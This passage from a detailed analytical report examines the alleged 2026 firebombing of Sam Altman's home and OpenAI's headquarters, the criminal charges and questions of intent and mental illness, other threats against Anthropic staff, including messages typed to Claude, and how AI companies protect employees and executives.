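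Other accounts put the attack at 3:30 or 4 am. The 3:30 time, which looks rounded, comes from the press release announcing the charges, SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). In a 14 April report, the Associated Press gave the time as 4 am. Reporters may have based that time on the police response, which KQED reported on the first day as coming at around 4:12 am. That would also explain why some stories have Moreno-Gama reaching OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour after the attack. Villalobos put Moreno-Gama's arrival at about 5 am, which is 48 minutes after the police response but 83 minutes after the throw.

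Cameras at the headquarters recorded him taking kerosene out of his backpack and hitting the glass doors with a chair. Security staff who approached him while he was holding the kerosene told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Villalobos reports this statement "in sum and substance", a legal phrase meaning the gist rather than the exact words.

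Officers who came to the building recognised him as the suspect from Altman's house and detained him, according to Associated Press' *Police arrest a suspect in a Molotov attack* (2026). They found a jug of kerosene, a lighter, a document and what the affidavit describes as incendiary devices.

### "Your Last Warning"

The document has three parts, all apparently written by Moreno-Gama. The first is titled "Your Last Warning", followed by his name. In it he stated that he had "killed / attempted to kill" Altman. He also urged others to commit crimes against AI companies' leaders and investors, and listed what he apparently believed were their names and addresses. He said he had to set an example to show he was sincere. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he asked readers to join his movement.

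The second part is about the danger AI poses to humanity, and its title refers to "our impending extinction". The third is a letter to Altman, for him to read if he survived. Moreno-Gama wrote that if Altman survived "by some miracle", he would take it as a divine sign that Altman should redeem himself.

On the day of the attack, he apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas. The affidavit does not give the time of the email, so it's unclear whether anyone could have read it before 3:37 am. Federal prosecutors say law enforcement learned of the email later.

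The document is the strongest public evidence that he meant to kill. The phrase "killed / attempted to kill" suggests he wrote it before he knew how the attack would turn out, and the letter suggests he expected Altman to die. The document is also evidence of a political purpose, since he justified the violence by citing the danger of AI and hoped others would copy it.

But the authorities have quoted only a few sentences from the document. Those are clear enough, and a prosecutor would choose clear ones for an affidavit. The rest might be just as clear, or it might contain passages that a psychiatrist would recognise as delusional. A jury would have to consider the whole document before deciding what it shows about his state of mind.

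### The gun in the hotel room and the search for a helper

On 12 April, a housekeeper at the San Francisco hotel reportedly found a firearm in a room registered to Moreno-Gama, and staff called the police. City prosecutors alleged that he had brought a gun, ammunition and a knife from Texas. If this was the same gun, he had left it behind when he went to Altman's house.

Both sides can use this in their arguments. A man who buys a gun for a trip to find a particular person has probably thought about shooting him. At the bail hearing, Trevisan went further and said that Moreno-Gama wanted to kill the people in the house or "flush them out and kill them when they left". It is hard to see how he would have killed them as they left without the gun. He might have had another weapon, but the affidavit does not list a gun or a knife among the items officers found on him at the headquarters.

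The same records show that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout for Moreno-Gama. Investigators thought he might have been coordinating with someone. Maxwell's headline calls her a "potential co-conspirator", but the call is weak evidence of conspiracy, which requires an agreement to commit a crime. A friend or relative could have called without knowing why he was in the city. There is no report that police have found her or charged anyone else. Moreno-Gama appealed for followers in the document, but that does not show he had any.

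### The charges

The District Attorney charged Moreno-Gama with eight offences at the house and three at the headquarters. Some news stories mention only the eight at the house. Federal prosecutors also charged him with two federal offences. The maximum state sentences in the table come from California's Penal Code, and "life" means life with the possibility of parole.

| Court and place | Charge | Intent to kill required? | Maximum sentence |
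|---|---|---|---|
| State, home | Attempted murder (two counts) | Yes | Life if premeditated, otherwise 9 years |
| State, home | Igniting a destructive device with intent to murder | Yes | Life |
| State, home | Possessing a destructive device with intent to injure | No | 7 years |
| State, home | Possessing a destructive device in a public place | No | 6 years |
| State, home | Arson of the gate; attempted arson; possessing an incendiary device | No | 3 years each |
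| State, headquarters | Attempted arson of an occupied building; possessing a flammable substance | No | 3 years each |
| State, headquarters | Attempted criminal threats | No | 18 months |
| Federal | Attempted destruction of property by fire or explosives | No | 20 years, with a minimum of 5 |
| Federal | Possessing an unregistered firearm | No | 10 years |

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the state charges together carry 19 years to life in prison. Only the three counts that require an intent to kill carry a possible life sentence, but a judge could still impose years in prison on the others. Prosecutors also allege that the defendant personally used an incendiary device, which can add to a sentence for attempted murder.

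The federal firearm charge relies on a legal definition of "firearm" that includes destructive devices, such as incendiary bombs. It does not concern the gun in the hotel room. Federal law makes it a crime to possess an unregistered destructive device, and Villalobos based the charge on a check showing that Moreno-Gama had no registered firearms or explosives.

The other federal charge depends heavily on what happened at OpenAI. It applies only to property used in interstate or foreign commerce, or in an activity that affects such commerce. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), another case about a Molotov cocktail thrown at a house, the Supreme Court held that the law does not cover an owner-occupied home that is not used for business. Villalobos does not specify which building the charge rests on, but OpenAI's headquarters is the safer basis. If Moreno-Gama had gone back to his hotel from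 Altman's house, federal prosecutors might have had only the firearm charge.

City prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with an attempted criminal threat, rather than a completed one, for the incident at the headquarters. The California Supreme Court recognised this crime in *People v. Toledo* (2001). It applies when someone tries to make a criminal threat but falls short of the full offence, for example because the listener never feels sustained fear. The guards who heard Moreno-Gama may have been too busy stopping him to feel such fear, but prosecutors have not explained their choice.

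Neither office has charged him with terrorism. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but doesn't make it a separate crime, although the label can affect an investigation and a sentence. In a statement, US Attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted "to change public policy or to coerce government and other officials". The Associated Press and Bloomberg Government reported the promise without the condition. The parts of the document published so far are about companies, their investors and possible followers, and contain no demand for a law or a government policy.

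### What attempted murder requires

To convict someone of attempted murder in California, a jury must find that the defendant intended to kill a person and took a direct but unsuccessful step towards doing so. A direct step goes beyond planning and preparation, so renting a car and buying kerosene would not be enough. Throwing a lit firebomb at the intended victim's house, however, would be hard to describe as preparation. The dispute over these charges is therefore almost entirely about intent.

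To convict Moreno-Gama of attempted murder, prosecutors have to prove that he meant to kill. If the fire had spread and killed someone, they could have sought a murder conviction by proving only that he knew he was endangering life and went ahead anyway. If the jury thinks he wanted to frighten Altman rather than kill him, it should acquit him of attempted murder, even if he didn't care about the danger.

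Attempted murder does not require that anyone be hurt. It also matters little whether Altman was at home, which officials had not said by 5 May, according to Newsday. A man who firebombs a house believing his intended victim is inside can be guilty of attempted murder even if the victim is elsewhere.

The second count of attempted murder concerns a security guard at the house, and it is harder to prove. California requires a separate intent to kill each alleged victim, so an intent to kill Altman is not enough. Prosecutors can meet that requirement by showing that the attacker meant to kill everyone in an area to make sure of killing his main target. The District Attorney's press release fits this theory, since it accuses Moreno-Gama of meaning to kill both a male resident and "anyone in the house". However, in *People v. Canizales* (2019), the California Supreme Court limited the theory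 to cases in which such an intent is the only reasonable conclusion from the circumstances. One firebomb that burned the top of a gate may not meet that standard. Moreno-Gama's alleged remark about killing anyone inside OpenAI's building would help the prosecution, though he made it elsewhere, more than an hour later.

### "A property crime at best"

Prosecutors argue that Moreno-Gama meant to kill Altman. They say he wrote that he had killed Altman or tried to, travelled from Texas to Altman's city with weapons and a list of names, and attacked when Altman was likely to be asleep. When guards confronted him at the headquarters, he allegedly talked about killing again. Matt Cobo, the acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious".

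Diamond Ward, Moreno-Gama's deputy public defender in the state case, says prosecutors have inflated a vandalism case to win a billionaire's support. She stressed at his first appearance that no one was injured. On 5 May she attributed his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI.

Ward has not publicly given evidence for this, but some of the known facts would help her. Moreno-Gama threw one device, which burned part of an outdoor metal gate, and ran. He did not try to enter the house, and he had apparently left his gun at the hotel. Someone who wanted to send a frightening message might have done the same. Judge Kenneth Wine, who heard the bail application, seemed to think Moreno-Gama had little skill, referring to throwing a firebomb at a house "no matter how incompetently".

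Incompetence is a poor defence to a charge of attempt, however, so it matters where Moreno-Gama was aiming. Throwing a firebomb at the gate would fit a protest or a warning, while trying to throw it over the gate would fit an attempt to burn the house. The fire at the very top of the gate is consistent with a throw that was meant to clear it and fell short. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege he threw it over a fence. The full video may be better evidence of his aim than the stills.

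The document is the larger problem for the defence. Someone who only wants to damage a gate has no obvious reason to write that he has killed or tried to kill its owner, or to leave the owner a letter in case he survives. Ward could argue that Moreno-Gama was boasting, or was too ill for anyone to take his words literally. The public evidence still favours the prosecution's argument about Altman, but its case about the guard is much weaker.

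Even if a jury agreed with Ward about intent, her phrase would understate the remaining charges. The federal arson charge is a property crime, but a conviction would mean at least five years in prison. California's attempted arson law also covers acts preliminary to setting a fire, so prosecutors do not have to show that he lit anything at the headquarters.

His lawyers also say that the case would look different if the victim had been an ordinary person, an argument that Nuha Abusamra, another deputy public defender, made to the judge at the bail hearing. Trevisan called the suggestion "offensive and untrue", and Jenkins had already said that the victim's wealth would not matter. In the published accounts, neither side cited similar cases for comparison. The victim's position probably did affect the federal case, but for a jurisdictional reason. Moreno-Gama allegedly went on to try to burn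 the headquarters of Altman's company, and an attack on a business gives federal prosecutors a basis for an arson charge that an attack on most private homes does not.

### Ideology and mental illness

At the defendant's first court appearance on 14 April, his lawyer, Ward, said he had a history of autism and mental illness and had been in "an acute mental health crisis". His parents said in a statement that he was a loving person who had recently fallen ill and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment. At the bail hearing, Ward added that he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. By 8 July she was saying that he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment.

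Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home appears*, a report of the first federal hearing on 1 May, quotes Jenkins as seeing "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". She said there was no evidence that the defendant was suffering from mental health problems. Her position became harder to defend in July, when the court heard that he had a diagnosis that would qualify him for mental health diversion, in which treatment replaces ordinary prosecution.

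The February appointment is the defence's best point. If medical records confirm it, Moreno-Gama sought help about two months before the attack, when he had no criminal case that a diagnosis could help. But even a confirmed psychotic illness would not show that he was psychotic on the morning of 10 April. Almost everything public about his condition that day comes from his lawyers, and Trevisan complained in May that they had blacked out most of the doctor's report they gave her. Ward replied that she had handed over what she intended to use and did not have to give the prosecution anything more until 30 days before trial.

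Autism is a developmental condition, not a form of psychosis, and the lawyers have not publicly explained how it would have led to the attack.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. A person may hear voices or have delusions, which are false beliefs that no evidence can shift. Someone in this state can still carry out a plan. For example, a man who wrongly believes that God has chosen him to save humanity can rent a car and book a hotel room. People often assume otherwise, and prosecutors sometimes encourage the assumption by listing everything a defendant managed to organise. Fein and Vossekuil's Secret Service study of people who attacked public figures found that many had histories of mental illness, and that attackers who were ill could still plan methodically. It also concluded that illness was rarely enough to explain an attack.

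A political motive is also compatible with psychosis. People who have studied AI for decades believe it could kill everyone, and that belief is not in itself a delusion. But a delusion could form around it, such as a conviction that killing one chief executive would prevent extinction, or that the believer had a unique duty to act. A sane person might reach the same conclusions through bad reasoning. To distinguish delusion from bad reasoning, a psychiatrist would want to know how Moreno-Gama came to his views, how he responded when people disagreed, and whether he had other unusual beliefs at the time.

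The published evidence is ambiguous about whether he was ill. The remark about a divine sign in the letter to Altman might be a symptom, or it might be ordinary religious language from a young man who, according to Ward, has strong support from his church. Jenkins cited his "mission" as a reason to doubt that he was ill, but belief in a special mission is also a common kind of delusion.

Illness and ideology may each explain part of what happened, so a report that describes him as an anti-AI extremist and one that describes him as a sick young man could both be right. His beliefs about AI would help to explain why he chose Altman and OpenAI. Without them, an illness might have led him to attack someone else, or no one. The illness might help to explain why he turned to violence when nearly everyone else who fears extinction from AI does not. But it can't be the whole explanation, because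 most people with psychosis never attack anyone.

Prosecutors must prove that Moreno-Gama intended to kill Altman, but not why. In California, a defendant can use evidence of a mental disorder to argue that he did not actually form the required intent. That would help Moreno-Gama if, for instance, he was so confused that he thought the house was empty. It would not help him if he had a delusion that Altman had to die, because he would still have intended to kill him.

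A defendant in that position might plead insanity instead, though the published reports mention only a plea of not guilty. In California, he would have to show that he was incapable of understanding what he was doing or of distinguishing right from wrong. The document would matter here as well, because he described his own acts in it as crimes. But a person with a delusion may know that an act is illegal and still not understand that it is wrong.

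### The state and federal cases since April

At the hearing on 14 April, Judge Wine kept Moreno-Gama in custody and delayed his arraignment by three weeks. The judge also ordered him to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he was released. On 5 May, Ward entered not guilty pleas for him and asked for a mental health evaluation, which the judge granted.

The bail hearing took place on a Tuesday in mid-May, apparently the 12th. Ward asked Judge Wine to release Moreno-Gama without bail or set bail at $10,000, noting that he had no criminal history and that his mother had moved to be near him during the case. Wine refused, finding clear and convincing evidence that Moreno-Gama was dangerous. He cited the violence and the "lengthy" time Moreno-Gama had spent planning. Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill, but said his own job at that hearing was to protect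 the public. The ruling did not decide questions of intent or sanity.

Reports differ on whether the defence wants diversion. Maxwell wrote on 11 June that the defendant's attorneys were seeking it. After the 8 July hearing, the public defender told reporters that the defence was not pursuing it "at this time", according to ABC7 San Francisco. The lawyers may have changed their plans, or the June report may have treated their interest in his mental health as a formal request. They can still request diversion, because the California Supreme Court held in *People v. Braden* (2023) that defendants may do so until their trial begins or they plead guilty or no contest.

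Besides a qualifying diagnosis, diversion would require the judge to find that the disorder played a significant part in the alleged crime, that treatment was likely to help, and that Moreno-Gama could be treated in the community without an unreasonable risk to public safety. Wine's view of the danger suggests that the last finding would be difficult to obtain. Defendants charged with attempted murder can still receive diversion. In early July 2026, a judge dismissed attempted murder charges against a Bay Area man accused of driving his family off a cliff, who had entered diversion two years earlier. Even if Moreno-Gama succeeded in state court, he would still face the federal case, where California's diversion law does not apply.

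In the federal case, his public defender, Jodi Linker, did not ask for his release at the 1 May hearing because the state was already holding him, but she reserved the right to ask later. The magistrate judge sent him into the custody of the US Marshals and set a preliminary hearing for 12 May. A judge uses a preliminary hearing to decide whether there is enough evidence to continue, but prosecutors can avoid it by first getting an indictment from a grand jury. No outcome of the hearing or indictment has been reported, and the federal charges were still pending on 8 July.

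The preliminary hearing in state court was first scheduled for 15 May. It was postponed at Moreno-Gama's request, and on 8 July the judge set it for 19 August. At that hearing, prosecutors would have had to show enough evidence for a trial, a much lower standard than proving guilt. ABC7's story of 8 July is the latest dated account of either case. No ruling from 19 August has been reported, nor has a trial date, plea deal or verdict in either court.

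## Cases in which the target or the motive is unclear

Moreno-Gama allegedly carried a document that named the man he wanted to kill and explained why. Most other incidents at AI companies have much less evidence of the target or motive. Two days after the attack on Altman's home, somebody apparently fired a gun nearby, and OpenAI said the shot was unrelated to Altman. Three days after that, a man in Anthropic's lobby told a guard that an executive was going to be killed, which could have been a threat or a warning. Other people threatened Anthropic over a refund or a claimed theft.

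### Testing the target and the motive

An incident meets the target test if the person chose an AI company, or someone connected with it, before acting. Good evidence of this includes naming the target, finding out where they work or travelling to them. Being near a famous person's house is poor evidence, because many people pass it every day for other reasons. The incident need not be violent, since a customer who sends a complaint has also chosen the company.

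An incident meets the motive test if the person acted because of a belief about AI, for example that it will cause extinction, destroy jobs or harm its users. An ordinary dispute with an AI company, such as a customer's anger over a refused refund, does not meet it. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the person would have had the same grievance if the company sold accounting software instead.

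An incident can meet the test for motive but not the test for target, or the reverse. Whoever shot at the Indianapolis councilman's home apparently objected to data centres but did not target an AI company. Other incidents involve an AI company but meet neither test. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Florida woman who told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. Anthropic reported her, deputies arrested her, and she said she had been using Claude as a diary. Counting every report from an AI company as a threat against one would wrongly include her case.

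For several incidents, the published evidence is too thin for a yes or a no.

| Incident in 2026 | AI company or person chosen beforehand? | Motive about AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Gunfire near Altman's home, 12 April | No good evidence of it | No evidence of it |
| Man in Anthropic's lobby, 15 April | Yes, a particular executive | Unknown |
| Job applicant's threat to the children of Anthropic staff | Yes | Apparently not; a claimed theft |
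| Message about bringing a pistol to Anthropic, June | Yes | No; a refund |
| Message about bombing Anthropic, July | Yes | Probably, judging by a later email |
| Message about a rifle and Anthropic's chief executive, August | Yes, if he meant it | Unknown |

### The gunfire of 12 April

The official account is the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026). At about 2:56 am on Sunday 12 April, officers responded to "possible shots fired" and learned that a car with two people in it had driven past a home around that time. Investigators identified the car's owner, detained two people in their twenties at another address, and seized three guns there. They booked both people into jail for negligent discharge of a firearm. The press release does not mention Altman or a motive, and it does not specify where the bullet went or whether any of the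 three guns had fired it.

News reports made the event sound more deliberate than the police release did, which describes the car driving past and does not mention a stop. According to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026), which cites the San Francisco Standard, the car stopped in front of Altman's property and the passenger appeared to fire a round. According to the Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026), security staff heard and reported the shot, and police traced the car using surveillance footage. A stop outside the house would be better evidence that the house was the target, though people also stop cars to argue, look at a phone or show off a gun.

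The reported times are also hard to reconcile. The Next Web puts the gunfire at around 1:40 am, more than an hour before the police response. If both times are right, either the guards waited to call or the police were slow to come. Either would be surprising if anyone thought the house was under attack two days after a firebombing. One of the times may also be wrong.

According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News Digital that the gunfire had no connection with Altman and that nothing suggested anyone had targeted his home. The first claim is stronger than the second, and it was a bold one to make within about a day, when police had not announced a motive. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid alarming staff or encouraging imitators. Still, the company had more reason than most to look for a connection, and it was probably in touch with the guards who heard the shot. Despite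 its title, Gizchina's *Two Attacks Near Sam Altman's Home in 48 Hours* (2026) points out that OpenAI's statement undermines the idea of a second targeted attack.

The choice of offence supports OpenAI's account. Section 246.3 of California's Penal Code defines negligent discharge as deliberately firing a gun in a grossly negligent way that could have injured or killed someone. The shooter need not have aimed at anything, so firing into the air from a car window can qualify. Maliciously shooting at an inhabited house is a separate crime under section 246 and carries up to seven years in prison, compared with three for negligent discharge. If officers had had good evidence that the passenger fired at Altman's home, they would probably have booked the pair for the more serious crime.

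The booking for negligent discharge does not rule out a chosen target. Police often choose a booking offence within hours, and prosecutors can add charges later. In *People v. Ramirez* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that anyone who commits the crime of shooting at an inhabited house also commits negligent discharge.

The timing of the gunshot is weaker evidence of targeting than it seems. Publicity about the firebombing could have drawn someone to the house. It also made guards more alert and reporters more interested, so a gunshot that might have received a few lines in March became international news in April. The Next Web reports that police traced the car to a nearby address. If the two people in the car lived there or were visiting, they had an ordinary reason to be in the area.

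Several reports also confuse booking with charging. Gizchina wrote that the two people had been "charged with negligent discharge", but the police release says only that officers booked them. Booking records an arrest, and the district attorney then decides whether to file charges. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, explained in a story about another shooting that the authorities must charge and arraign a jailed suspect within 48 hours or release them. The two people were still in custody on 13 April, according to The Next Web. No charge, release or verdict has been reported since, and police have not announced a motive. The gunfire should therefore not count as an attack on Altman or as an act of opposition to AI unless new evidence appears.

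### The man in Anthropic's lobby

The Wall Street Journal reported on 15 July 2026 that a man had followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April. He was carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it and told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed", according to Mad Cornish Projectionist's *Tech Executives Are Hiring Security as Backlash Toward AI Gets Violent* (2026), a repost of a summary from the photography site PetaPixel. Brinsa's article dates a similar incident to days after the August rifle message. This is almost certainly the same incident with the wrong date, since PetaPixel had described it on 17 July, but readers could mistakenly count it twice.

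The man might have been making a threat. People who threaten others often make a prediction instead of saying "I will", because a prediction frightens the listener but lets the speaker deny having made a threat. He also got past the entrance by using a particular person's name, which suggests some preparation.

He might instead have heard someone else talk about killing the executive and gone to the company to warn it. Members of Stop AI gave a similar warning in November 2025, when they told the police and the companies that they feared what Sam Kirchner might do. If one of them had instead walked into OpenAI's lobby and told a guard that an employee was going to be killed, their words would have been nearly the same as his. Most people with a warning would phone, but someone who distrusts the police or has failed to get through might come in person.

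He might also have been in a mental health crisis, for example if he believed voices had told him about a murder. This explanation is compatible with either of the others, since a man with a delusion may sincerely be trying to save the executive or believe he has to do the killing himself.

The contents of the envelope would help to separate these possibilities, since any letter inside might contain a demand, a warning or something incoherent. It would also help to know whether the man named a killer, how he said he knew about the plan, and whether he had contacted the executive before. Boguslaw, an investigative reporter for *The American Prospect*, quotes the Journal as writing that several people involved in incidents reported to police "were already being tracked by Anthropic security". If the lobby visitor was one of them, the company would have had some history to compare with his behaviour,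 making him much easier to judge than a stranger.

Police did not arrest him, possibly because his words would be hard to prosecute as a criminal threat under California law. A statement that someone is going to be killed does not identify the killer and could be a sincere warning. Words spoken to a guard can count as a threat to the executive if the speaker meant them to be passed on, but prosecutors would still need evidence that they were passed on and that the executive was afraid.

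Following an employee into a building might be trespass, but trespass is usually a misdemeanour in California. Police generally can't arrest someone without a warrant for a misdemeanour they did not see, unless a witness such as a guard makes a citizen's arrest. A company may prefer to get the person out of the building and record their name.

Police may have thought he was dangerous even though they did not arrest him. California lets officers take someone to hospital for up to 72 hours of assessment if they have probable cause to believe that a mental disorder makes the person a danger to themselves or others. This counts as a detention for treatment, not an arrest, so news reports could still say that no arrest was made.

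The target is clearer in the lobby incident than in the gunfire. The envelope suggests that the man had a particular executive in mind before he arrived, whether he wanted to harm or protect that person. His motive is unknown. He went to an AI company five days after the firebombing, so a connection with AI is plausible, but he might have been preoccupied with the executive for personal reasons, or he might have read about the attack and feared another.

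### The job applicant

The Journal also reported that a job applicant who had used a false name allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic staff over a claimed theft. The case easily passes the target test, because the applicant had dealt with the company and the alleged threat was against its employees' families. It apparently fails the motive test, because someone who believes a company stole from them is complaining about their own loss and could have the same complaint against a bank.

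The case would be harder to classify if the claimed theft involved AI. Suppose an applicant believed that a company had stolen their idea for a new model. The dispute would be about AI, but the applicant would be angry about losing the credit or the money, and might be happy to see the model built under their own name. By contrast, an applicant who threatened staff to stop the model from being built would have a motive that concerned AI itself.

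Personal and ideological grievances put different people at risk. Someone who thinks Anthropic robbed them has little reason to go to OpenAI next, but someone who thinks AI will kill everyone could target people at any company building it. Moreno-Gama allegedly listed leaders and investors from more than one. A personal grievance is also less likely to attract followers, since few strangers will take up a cause over one person's lost property. It may be easier to settle too, if the company can return what the person lost or show that it never had it. But a person with a delusion about a theft may treat every denial as further proof.

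A personal grievance is not necessarily less dangerous than a political one. Fein and Vossekuil's Secret Service study found that people attacked public figures for reasons that included avenging a perceived wrong, becoming famous, ending their own pain and bringing about political change. A threat to a child is equally frightening to a parent at Anthropic whether the person making it cares about a theft or about extinction.

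A threat against a child can also be a criminal threat against the parent who hears it. Without a criminal charge, an employer can still ask a civil court for a workplace violence restraining order. The employer has to show that the person made a credible threat of violence, meaning a deliberate statement or pattern of behaviour that would make a reasonable person afraid and has no legitimate purpose. The applicant's false name is an obstacle to both remedies, because the company has to identify them before a court can order them to do anything. It also makes the danger harder to judge, since a security team can't check the applicant's history or tell whether they have written before under another name.

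### Threats typed to Claude

Anthropic reported threats against its executives and employees to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which relies on police records that the San Francisco Standard reviewed. In five cases, the user wrote the threat to Claude or to the company's customer support service. The total covers only one company's reports to one police department, so it is a poor guide to how Anthropic compares with other developers. Threats to staff at Google DeepMind, based in London, or Meta, based in Menlo Park, would normally go to other police forces. Anthropic can also read what people type to its chatbot, and few companies in other industries receive threats that way.

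In June, a user in Oklahoma wrote in Anthropic's support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. He had spent more than $1,000 on credits to build an app and was angry about glitches in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He wanted a refund and could not reach a human support agent. A security employee found that he had a criminal history involving violence and told police that the threat was credible, but noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later confirmed that he had sent the message and said the company was right to report him. He still uses Claude, and he was a paying customer who wanted the product to work better, so it would be misleading to count him as an opponent of AI.

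The bomb threat of 29 July is harder to classify. A user told Claude that they would take 20 pounds of C4, a plastic explosive, to Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that afternoon, and demanded that Claude call 911. The user also wrote "I'm not in crisis". Claude replied with a suicide helpline and an emergency number. Anthropic reported the message the next day. An analyst told police that he did not believe the threat was credible, because no attack had occurred, and that he did not think the company was afraid, since its offices were closed that week.

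By the time the analyst spoke to police, the afternoon in the message had passed, so he knew that the attack had not happened as described. Nobody could have known that when the message arrived. The user's motive became a little clearer in November, when they told the Standard by email that "the damage AI does to people with neurodivergent profiles is beyond egregious". The incident probably passes the motive test because that is a belief about AI. But the user wrote the email about three months later and declined to answer questions, so it may not explain what they were thinking in July. The complaint is also about harm to users, which is a different objection from the fear of extinction that motivates Stop AI.

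In August, a user wrote to Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". The man later told the Standard that he had been "just fucking around" and was embarrassed. Police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September. People in trouble for a threat have a reason to call it a joke, so his explanation alone is weak evidence. If he was joking, the message is not evidence of his views on AI.

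It is unclear how seriously Anthropic took the threat. According to Brinsa, the company told officers that the man intended to kill its employees, but it did not report the Friday afternoon message until the following Tuesday morning. The employee who spoke to police said that he was not worried for his own safety and that the company wanted a record of the incident. The delay suggests that the company did not expect an attack over the weekend, though staff may not have read the message until Monday. Even if the company thought an attack unlikely, it could still have wanted the police to know about the message.

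Intent to threaten is also harder to prove when someone typed the words to a chatbot, because a person typing to Claude may assume that no human will read them. The bomb message is stronger evidence of intent because the user demanded that Claude call 911, and so apparently wanted the authorities to hear. The Oklahoma man wrote to a support service, where he had been trying to reach a human. The rifle message might have been meant only for Claude, which would make it more like the Florida woman's diary.

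Police would need the exact words and the conversation around them to decide which of these it was, but in the rifle case they had neither. Boguslaw, citing the Standard, writes that Anthropic did not show officers the messages and gave its internal policy as the reason. The officers therefore could not check the company's description of a threat, or the man's own account if they spoke to him, against what he wrote.

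## How the companies protect staff and executives

Police made no arrest over the man in Anthropic's lobby or the job applicant, and by early September they had made none over the rifle message. A person who has frightened a company's staff often stays free. The company can respond by making its buildings harder to enter, guarding particular people, or asking the police and the courts for help. Ordinary employees depend mostly on building security, while some executives also have guards at home.

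### Offices

Office security mainly controls who gets in. Employees open doors with electronic badges, visitors sign in, and guards look out for anyone who has done neither. Someone can still walk in behind a person who has just used a badge, which is a good reason to have guards as well. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that a man in Anthropic's lobby did this and a guard rushed over to stop him.

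OpenAI uses turnstiles, which make it harder to follow someone in, and walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Meta keeps other staff out of the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers are mainly a defence against spies, but a locked inner door would also delay an attacker who got past reception.

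The security teams that handle threats also deal with espionage. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Cameras had recorded one of the company's engineers near the room on several earlier dates, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The authorities arrested him on 9 October and charged him with intercepting spoken communications or trying to. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The complaint does not allege spying, but the Director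 of National Intelligence linked the arrest to foreign threats. Constantin writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. She also mentions Anthropic's national security advisory council, but Anthropic (2025) described its job as finding government uses for AI rather than protecting the company.

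When a possible attacker is nearby, a company needs a fast way to tell everyone what to do. It can keep people indoors if the danger is outside the building, or evacuate them if there is a fire or a danger inside. With a day or more of notice, it can keep the building nearly empty. Anthropic did this for two days in August 2026 after its security contractor, Allied Universal, warned that guards might strike, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. The guards' union said nobody had called a strike vote. The closure caused little disruption because Anthropic required staff in the office only about a quarter of the time, but the company evidently needed the contractor's guards to keep its offices open.

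Staff are easiest to identify when they are entering or leaving the office. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees to take off their badges and avoid clothes with the company logo. Hiding a badge is easy and stops strangers from learning where someone works, but it does little against an attacker who already knows an employee's name.

California law also sets minimum standards. Since 2023, most employers there can't punish employees who leave or stay away because they reasonably believe a criminal act has made the workplace unsafe. Since July 2024, most have also had to maintain a written plan for preventing workplace violence, give staff a way to report threats without retaliation, and keep a log of violent incidents that employees can ask to see. The 2024 requirements don't cover people working from a place they choose, such as their home.

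### Executives and their homes

Executive protection often begins with an outside firm assessing the risks to a particular person. The firm may recommend guards, a driver, home cameras and alarms, and private flights. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the usual reason for spending so much on one person: Mark Zuckerberg is "synonymous with Meta", so people angry with the company are often angry with him.

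The firebombing of Altman's home is the best public evidence of how well home security protects AI executives. The guards and cameras did not deter the attacker, but they probably limited the damage and helped police identify a suspect.

Home addresses are hard to keep secret, partly because data brokers collect and sell them along with other personal details. Security firms ask these brokers to delete their clients' records. California made this easier in 2026 by opening a website where residents can send one deletion request to every registered broker. The law behind the website exempts information that governments make public. Deletion also doesn't remove copies people have already made, so it would now do little for anyone whose address was on the list that Moreno-Gama allegedly carried.

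James Hamilton, a former FBI agent who runs a security firm, advises clients to hide what they can but assume someone will eventually find their house, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent*. Relatives make hiding harder. Sid Kosaraju, president of the security company Crisis24, said its own hackers had worked out his daughter's movements from public information. Both men advise starting with the family's own posts, which costs little, though both sell protection.

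### From a warning to the police

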